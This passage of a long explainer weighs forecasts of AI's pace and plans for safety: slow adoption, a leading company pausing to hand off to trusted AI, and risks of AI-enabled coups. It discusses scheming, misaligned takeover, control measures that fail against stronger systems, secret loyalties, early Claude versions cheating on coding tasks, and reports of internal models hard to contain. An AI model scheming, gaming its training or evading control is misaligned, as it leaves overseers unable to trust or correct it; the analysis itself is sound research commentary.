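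They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which changed almost everything. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing fast. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view. Their scenario differs from the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, in which progress itself levels off.

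### From a new model to a changed world

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor that writes programs. People and firms start to use the product. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and experience from the later stages informs the earlier ones.

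Users can be slow to adopt a product even when it costs them nothing extra. According to the guide, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, and use jumped only when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. The last stage is the slowest because many parties have to act together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories, which also took decades to pay off.

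Where mistakes could cause serious harm, caution slows adoption further. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, quotes the essay's evidence at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

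The physical world also limits how fast AI systems can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could safely attempt the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires trials on people, as in medicine and economic policy.

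The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, even though the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that many people can use AI without using it much: 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. For loss of control, what people let AI decide matters more than either figure, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides what to prescribe.

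### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system could achieve almost any goal, an assumption behind most stories of AI takeover. They argue that intelligence is hard to define on a single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans gained most of their power from tools and institutions, while their brains stayed much the same. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI can also make people more capable.

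From this they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. More computation keeps improving play in chess, but they think skilled forecasting teams already extract nearly all the information there is, and that the rest is chance.

Scott Alexander, replying for the other camp, saw no reason to think that evolution had brought humans to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because they compare AI with people who use every available tool. The AI Futures Project also thinks that disputes over the definition of intelligence matter only in close cases, since nobody needs an exact scale to know that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

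The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee raised a similar doubt in July 2026, after the release of *AI 2040*. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he described a chasm between himself and "those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence". He added that both sides find their views so intuitive that they struggle to discuss them. Thezvi, who believes that sufficiently advanced AI could do practically everything, said he had not found an argument that would persuade people like Lee.

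Lee's objection is strongest against the parts of *AI 2027* that require extraordinary feats, such as building a million robots a month within about a year. It is weaker against the part where officials hand over responsibilities to AI because its advice is good, since the AI would only need to exploit people's trust.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

If harm arises mainly when people use AI, defences can be placed where they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which restricts who may build or release dangerous AI to keep it from people who might misuse it.

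They developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, but at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only those few months. To delay it longer, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control where researchers may work. It might then need to do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

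Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and tested their code automatically, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and that governments track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

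The same essay concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to redesign an organisation or win over a regulator before they use a new model. Schools, hospitals and power grids could be in danger while their defences catch up. Resilience, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, also depends on the same slow institutions that they expect to delay AI's spread. It requires many agencies and companies to act, and they admit that the American government is bad at organising this.

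They are more confident about controlling the AI systems themselves. They wrote in their guide that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Whatever a system's aims are, a company can limit what it accesses, log what it does and require human approval for important actions. The AI Futures Project accepts such measures for weak systems but expects them to fail against systems much more capable than their overseers.

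### No single moment at which control is lost

On this view, a system has power only where somebody has given it access, and thousands of organisations make that decision separately. A bank that regrets letting an agent approve loans can take the job back, whatever other organisations do. *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, summarises their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* as stating that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.

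If AI spreads slowly, a deliberate slowdown looks like a mistake. It would delay cures and cheaper services and give governments sweeping new powers in order to hold back models whose effects would arrive slowly anyway. Thezvi thinks people who don't expect superintelligence soon are wrong about what is coming, but he agrees that they should oppose a deal like the one in *AI 2040* and say so plainly.

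But slow change can still end in loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how ordinary adoption, one sensible decision at a time, could continue until people no longer matter to the economy or the state. Decades would give people more chances to notice and turn back than months would. It is less clear whether they would use those chances, because institutions that are slow to adopt a technology can be just as slow to get rid of it. Air traffic control, for example, has kept using systems long after it was widely agreed that they should be replaced.

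### Coding output and software releases

Programming is a hard test for the view that AI spreads slowly, because programmers adopted AI early and their work is already digital. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what happened next.

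Researchers measured output at several points between writing code and publishing a program. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program published for others to use. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

The gap is large, but a little smaller than it looks. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30%.

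Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human steps that follow the coding, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula for such cases, an output *Y* depends on AI-assisted work *X* and human work *H*:

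Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If *X* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, *Y* rises to about 1.24. Even if *X* becomes infinite, *Y* reaches only about 1.26. The rise to 2.8 therefore produces nearly all the gain that *X* can provide, and any further gain has to come from speeding up or replacing the human part.

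The researchers also found that new apps have multiplied on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release hasn't grown. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and either explanation fits the data.

This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why a faster tool doesn't speed up an industry by the same amount. It is weaker evidence of how long that gap will last, since better agents could also take over reviewing and testing. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, including the code that AI companies use for research.

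### The Remote Labor Index

A second set of numbers, from October 2025 and November 2026, fits less well with the view that AI spreads slowly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had done, most of them for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

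An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI was far from able to do freelancers' varied work on its own.

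On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, had scored 41.3% on the index, more than sixteen times the figure from thirteen months earlier. Anthropic put both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the index measures ability, which they never predicted would stall. A project passes if a client would accept the work, even if no client has ever bought such work from an AI system. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that involve physical labour, dealing with other people, or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, all of which slow adoption. At a pass rate of 41%, a client who gave an agent 100 such projects would get about 41 acceptable results, but somebody would have to check all 100 to find them.

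Even so, the rise weakens one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They stress the gap between a model that does well on tests and a product that does useful work, and this index was designed to measure useful work. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over to AI, because each has a written brief and a finished product, and the client doesn't have to reorganise anything. Slow adoption even there would be strong evidence for the slow view, while a switch within a year or two would suggest that the barriers are much weaker than they expect, at least for work of this kind.

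### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out the views the two groups share. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together after a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Much of the agreement between the two camps depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. This agreement is less significant than it seems, because a system that can do everything people do would get around most barriers to adoption almost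 by definition.

Both camps thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail at errands like booking a flight in 2029. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. AI has since begun to make independent discoveries in mathematics. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. The three *AI 2027* writers had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

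They also agreed on many policies. Because alignment is unsolved, both camps think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems on its own. They support independent audits of developers, published safety measures, better protection for whistleblowers, and government staff who understand the technology. Both want AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its faults through wide use. They also think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

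Later evidence has weakened one of the article's shared assumptions, that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticised Google for overstating what its agents had done in building an operating system. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

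### Slow adoption outside, fast research inside

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that events can move fast as long as AI companies adopt AI, which they already have, even if hospitals and law firms don't. AI companies' staff are expert users, few regulations slow them down, and they can use a new model before anyone else has access to it. If AI speeds up their research enough to produce superintelligence, it could then help overcome the barriers to adoption elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, the only other adopters who matter much are the government and the armed forces.

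Most of the evidence for slow adoption doesn't count against this reply. A research team doesn't need customers, so we can learn little about it from the flat figures from the app marketplaces. Early slowness doesn't settle the matter either, since *AI 2027* also describes a world that looks fairly ordinary until research accelerates. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, makes the related point that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue as past technologies did.

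Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because AI systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast they can learn. The AI Futures Project replies that this assumes AI will always need far more experience than people do, and points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months.

Their other answer is that research has bottlenecks of its own. If AI made 80% of the work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only about five times faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers judged the agents' work and rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI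 research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, August 2026) reported that the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and answered criticism by adding caveats when they needed a new approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to MIT Technology Review, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the test. They also expect quick progress on research tasks whose results a computer can check, but doubt this will be enough for an intelligence explosion. In the *Asterisk* article they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

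## A few leading companies hold controllable systems and use their lead for safety

In this scenario, the company with the most capable AI systems takes safety seriously and has a lead of some months over its rivals. It develops its systems to a chosen level of capability, then pauses and uses them for safety research while people can still control them. It resumes development only when it can build a successor it has good reason to trust, or when its lead runs out.

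The plan requires no treaty or new law, so it appeals to people who expect events like those in *AI 2027* and doubt that governments will act in time. But the leading company has to be willing to give up an advantage it worked hard to gain.

### Karnofsky's Magma

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out an early version of this scenario in a series of posts in 2022. He imagined a company, Magma, that expects within a year to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else could deploy something similar. To keep the problem concrete, Karnofsky assumed the rest of the world looked much as it did when he was writing.

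*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a dilemma for Magma, a hypothetical AI company. If Magma moves too fast, it could cause a catastrophe by deploying AI with the wrong aims. If it moves too slowly, a less careful developer could cause the same catastrophe a little later. Karnofsky proposed that Magma build systems that are both powerful and safe enough to use, then use them to reduce the danger from other developers. These systems could patch the security holes that a rival's misaligned AI would exploit, improve alignment methods that Magma then gives away, or help an outside body monitor other AI projects.

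Karnofsky gave that outside body, which might be a nonprofit or an international agency, a large role. It would track AI projects, press for better safety measures and try to get dangerous projects shut down, so Magma was never supposed to make the whole world safe by itself. Later plans for a leading company rely much less on such a partner and assume a shorter lead.

He thought nobody should be confident about the result and had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. Two forecasters who later extended the scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 25% and 56%. They also estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by only about 3% and 0.4% respectively. If they are right, whether Magma avoids a catastrophe depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be.

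Karnofsky later called support for a careful AI company the trickiest item on his list of ways to reduce the risk. Such a company can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will keep their word. Until its systems are dangerous, the leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. He disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, the company that has since written most openly about a plan of this kind.

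### Trial and error with many checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) deals with the narrower task of aligning the first AI systems that work at about the level of human experts. It argues that developers can't count on having the many years that a thorough science of alignment could take. It proposes that they rely on trial and error, with enough independent checks (the "bumpers") to catch their mistakes.

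Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it at several points using different methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they deploy the model inside and outside the company and keep monitoring it. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach.

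This approach rests on the hypotheses that the process will end after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which gets through it will very probably be aligned. In support, Anthropic says it found signs of cheating on coding tasks in early versions of Claude 3.7 and partly corrected them by adjusting the training. It also says researchers have seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers would probably not have learned of a fault that no test could catch.

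According to the essay, every retraining slightly favours models that happen to pass the checks, whether or not they are aligned. With a full set of good checks, a company might retrain thousands of times before this matters, but with only two or three checks, the process could go wrong after a handful of attempts. Each attempt might also mean discarding much of an expensive training run, in which case the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave the company enough time.

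Researchers who favour such plans expect containment and monitoring to hold only up to some level of capability. Anthropic argues that by then a company should have trustworthy systems at the level of human experts, which can do much of the research needed to align the next ones. The first AI systems to do this research therefore have to be aligned before anyone knows how to align their successors.

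### A roadmap for a lead of months

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen developed this idea furthest in an alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040*. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and wrote it for Plan C, in which there is no deal with China and a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders will slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, but they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to win.

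The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI systems triple the pace of AI research labour or can do nearly all the work a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen think that AI systems before that point are too weak to threaten human survival directly or to transform safety research. The company uses this phase to develop its safeguards and tests.

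In the second phase, which they call mitigation and elicitation, the systems become very useful but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious worry. The company keeps improving them while getting as much safety work out of them as it can. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times faster on average during the period that ends when AI surpasses the best human coders. Capabilities research would speed up more, because people and computers can check its results more easily.

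In the third phase, the pause, the company stops making its systems more generally capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It keeps the rest because the systems will still need some lead time after the handoff. In the fourth phase, AI systems run the research, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions, and the people at the company no longer need a strategy of their own.

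Greenblatt and Larsen recommend stopping at the lowest level of capability at which a handoff could work if the systems were also aligned. Systems at that level could automate both AI research and continuing safety work. A company that stopped earlier would get less help from its AI during the pause, while one that went further would take on more risk for little benefit, since people would have to check the extra research before relying on it and their reading speed limits how much they can check. Nobody knows where this level lies, and Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would speed up AI research at that point is 5 to 100 times.

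Several circumstances would move the stopping point. A company with an unusually large lead could also pause earlier. The risk of losing control of its systems before they reach the usual level might also lead a company to stop early. With a short lead, though, Greenblatt and Larsen think it is probably safer overall to accept some of that risk and keep more time for making the handoff safe. If China's progress depends mainly on stealing American models, slowing down early gives up very little, because China would slow down too. A company might go past the usual level if it still had research to finish and had strong evidence that its systems were not scheming.

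### When a company could hand over

A handoff needs systems that can do research nobody can easily check, such as working out whether a new training method would change a model's aims. AI systems have tended to be worse at such questions than at coding, where a computer can score the answer. To measure this ability, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest asking a system to rediscover unpublished results, or giving it only what people knew in 2005 and seeing whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible today. Another suggestion is to have it design a rocket without trial runs and then see whether the rocket flies.

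The systems must also be free of scheming, or their results on all the other tests would mean little. They must accept correction, which means following instructions from the proper channel, such as a political institution, and never undermining people's attempts to oversee or change them. The roadmap has much less detail on how to test for this than on how to test ability, which is a serious gap because the plan depends on both.

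Finally, the good qualities have to last as AI systems build their successors. Greenblatt describes a suitable system as being in a "basin of good deference", meaning it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all these respects. Even a small risk might be too high if it stayed constant across generations. If each new generation had a 2% chance of losing the intended aims, the chance of keeping them through 20 generations would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and 20 generations might not take long after a handoff. The first system therefore has to be good enough at alignment research to make each later step safer than the one before.

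### A six-month lead

Suppose a company reaches the stopping point on January 1, and its closest rival will reach the same point on July 1. The company keeps one month for its AI systems to use after the handoff, which leaves five months for the pause. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up of safety research, *s*, depends on the speed-up of AI research, *r*, as follows:

s = r^0.6

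The table applies this to both ends of Larsen's range and to a speed-up of 15, which Greenblatt associates with AI that surpasses the best human coders.

| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | Safety work done in five months, at the human pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 13 months |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 25 months |
| 100 times | 15.8 times | 79 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind once AI passes the best coders. Five months could still bring as much progress as a few years normally would, but nobody can tell in advance whether that would be enough.

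Some of the work is harder to speed up. Suppose that finding a fault, retraining the model and auditing it again takes six weeks. Five months is then enough time for three attempts. If each has a 30% chance of producing a system fit for a handoff, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A three-month lead, with the same month in reserve, would allow only one attempt, for a 30% chance. A twelve-month lead would allow seven, for a chance of about 92%.

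The 30% figure is invented, and real attempts would not be independent, because a fault that the company doesn't understand is likely to recur. The company also has to recognise whether an attempt has succeeded. If an audit wrongly passes a misaligned system in March, the company will end the pause by handing off to that system, leaving the remaining months unused. Theft is another danger, because a rival that stole the model in February would catch up immediately, and the company would no longer have a lead to protect the rest of the pause.

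### What the company can do if time runs out

If no system has passed by June 1, the company can hand over to one it doubts or look for an alternative. Greenblatt and Larsen consider letting rivals overtake it, which they call self-immolation. The company would stop for good, put everything into safety and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. This would show governments and competitors that it meant its warnings. But the new leader might apply the methods badly or not at all, and chief executives would push hard to stay ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company is unlikely to make this choice, though they find it quite plausible that people will later think it was obviously right.

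Another way out is to make human minds fast enough to keep up, most likely by copying brains into software. In Greenblatt's very tentative view, this might take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, so it is nearly hopeless for a company with only months to spare. The company could also keep its AI under control and use it to gain a military advantage that would give it more time. That would need a government's backing and would amount to a different plan.

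A company with a short lead may do better to work on extending it than to spend it on research. Its AI systems could design ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations that convince officials of the danger. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation, so even a modest chance of achieving that cooperation could be worth more than a few extra weeks of research. However, he and Larsen warn that even good evidence of scheming might not persuade governments, and that a company should prepare for that.

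Even if the leader succeeds, rivals could still build misaligned systems after the handoff. If alignment takes few extra resources, the leader can give the method away and expect others to use it. If it takes many, the leader's AI systems have to outpace all rivals, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. There might be little time to do this. In 2024, DeepSeek matched an early OpenAI reasoning model within about ten weeks, apparently without stealing it.

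Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan. They defend the plan as the best use of limited resources when other developers would be more reckless. They also expect real companies to do worse, probably by developing their systems past the point where they should have stopped and then putting off a deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved. People would gradually become too slow to follow the work, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it or checking whether the systems were ready.

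### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain, the leading company, responds to the warnings about Agent-4 by voting to slow down. OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The US government brings other American companies' compute under OpenBrain and imposes outside oversight, and researchers from elsewhere join the alignment team. OpenBrain then trains new models whose reasoning people can read, so researchers can notice misalignment as it develops. This approach eventually leads to a superintelligence that does what the committee wants.

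The story shows how much a company with a short lead may need a government's help. China's DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee votes, which would leave hardly any time for a pause like the one in the example. Pooling American compute speeds up OpenBrain and removes its domestic rivals. In the later variant from AI Futures Project, American rivals are only a month behind, so a company that stopped without help would soon be overtaken.

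AI Futures Project found this ending harder to write than the race ending, because the writers had to get from a bad starting position to a good outcome. thezvi called it a "hail mary pass", a desperate last attempt that the writers let succeed to show that success is possible in theory. That seems fair, since the ending depends on finding proof in time, a government that acts within weeks and an alignment method that works soon after its invention. Still, the story shows what a company would need to have ready before such a vote.

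### How far 2026 resembles the plan

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This is close to Karnofsky's suggestion that Magma use its systems to strengthen the world's defences before less careful developers caught up.

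In other ways it was quite different from the plan. Anthropic was mainly worried that people might misuse the model, and it kept developing more capable ones. On June 9, about two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The size of the lead was also unclear. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, judged in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

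By November the doubts extended to the companies' own use of their models. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November 24) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

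Staff were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. Leaders at both companies have publicly supported limits on the pace of development, but several employees told her that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit first.

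These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and the article doesn't describe the tests in enough detail to judge them. If the accounts are accurate, the companies have reached the plan's central decision with much of the preparation missing. The plan assumes that the leading company can still control its systems when it stops. It also assumes a single leader with time to spare, but in these accounts two companies reached the same position at about the same time.

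Anthropic's reply also points to a common confusion between withholding a model and pausing development. A company that keeps a model to itself protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the company can still use the model to build the next one, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

### Who controls an obedient AI

The main objection to the plan is that it concentrates power, even if every technical part succeeds. An AI system that reliably follows instructions gives great power to whoever issues them, and the plan gives one company control of the strongest systems, perhaps for months, while nobody else has anything comparable.

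Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think that needing people's cooperation limits those in power and that AI could remove this limit, but they focus on deliberate seizures of power. Officials can delay carrying out an illegal order, and employees can resign or talk to the press, whereas AI systems doing the same work might obey.

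One danger they describe is that organisations replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the person at the top. A head of government could fill ministries and armed forces with systems that obey every order, including illegal ones. Nobody has to tamper with the systems, because the loyalty is a design choice, and it might look quite reasonable to a commander who wants reliable weapons.

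Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. Someone inside a company could train its models to serve him while appearing to serve their users. If those models helped build later ones, or systems for the army, the hidden loyalty could spread to places where he had no official power. This resembles scheming, except that a person chose the hidden aim. A chief executive might need only a few compliant employees. He could tell them he was investigating spies and quietly ask for extra access. In a company full of rumours about espionage, the teams might never discuss these requests with each other.

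The last danger is exclusive access. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan, influence politics, break into computer systems and design weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. This danger applies most directly to the plan, because a company's lead is by definition a period of exclusive access.

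The plan could even supply a motive for a coup. A chief executive who believes that a careless rival is about to end the world could use that belief to justify stopping the rival by almost any means. Greenblatt and Larsen's list of ways to stop competitors after a handoff includes sabotage and, at the extreme, the leading company taking over the world. They present these as possible end states and don't recommend a coup. But someone who wanted power for its own sake could give the same reasons as someone who sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and colleagues would struggle to tell them apart.

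In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials controls the superintelligence. Humanity survives, but a handful of people decide its future, so preventing extinction doesn't prevent oligarchy. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo described the scenario's two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Scott Alexander similarly wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the likely result of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was "oligarchy or extinction".

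### Secrecy and the proposed remedies

Secrecy makes all of these dangers worse. If the best models stay inside a company, legislators and the public may not know what the models can do or whose orders they follow. Outsiders may learn of a new ability only when the company chooses to show it. Mills gives the example of an unreleased research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that announces a proof can still hide an equally large advance in military planning.

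There are also good reasons for secrecy, since a stolen model would end the lead and published research can help a careless rival. Karnofsky wanted Magma to share safety findings with everyone and more sensitive results only with careful developers. He recognised that these categories often overlap, because a method for making AI safer may also make it more powerful. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, instead praised *AI 2040* for sharing information and access widely. He contrasted this with an idea of safety in which only companies, governments and chosen partners have the best models.

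A company can avoid part of this conflict by guarding a model's parameters closely while publishing what the model can do, what rules it is trained to follow and how much compute goes to each kind of work. None of that information would let a rival copy the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this sort of openness, along with strong security to stop anyone from tampering with the models. They want companies to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when the company's own leaders ask, and to have outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them alone.

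They recommend that governments adopt rules barring officials from using state AI systems for partisan ends, and that legislatures and courts have enough technical staff to oversee the executive. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough automated weapons to stage a coup.

Several of these measures would be only a small burden on a careful company. Audits for misalignment can also check for secret loyalties, since in both cases the model conceals an aim. The company can give auditors, legislators and outside safety researchers supervised access without handing the model to competitors. Requiring two or more people from different parts of the company to approve any change to a model's instructions would slow research slightly but make a lone plotter's work much harder.

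Wider access to the most powerful capabilities is more difficult. If rivals get access too, the lead becomes less useful, and if only the government gets it, the government may end up with the concentrated power instead. The remedies also need someone to enforce them. A company can promise to publish its rules and admit auditors, but it can break that promise under pressure from a rival two months behind, and its own employees would have to be the ones to object. The plan's great advantage was that a company could carry it out without waiting for a government. But protecting the public from that company requires a legislature or court with the power to inspect it, and neither can acquire the necessary expertise during a five-month pause.

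## A national government slows or takes over AI development

A government can change the course of AI development without another country's consent. It can slow its own companies by law, merge them into a national project, or sabotage projects abroad. Most proposals concern the United States because the leading companies are American and a federal rule would bind them all.

### Rules that slow a country's own companies

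According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, covers what the government could do before other countries join in. It defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear. Its five writers developed four options in about a week and call them tentative, but they think the government could impose the simplest today with almost no preparation.

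A government could impose a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. They could still earn money but could not train new frontier models. The pause would allow a little progress, since companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

A rule meant to last longer would divide a company's compute among different uses. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. If a company had been using half its compute to make models more capable, the rule would cut that amount tenfold. Some safety research also makes models more capable. If that research is counted as another 5% of compute, the cut would be fivefold. Progress would probably slow by less than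 that, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

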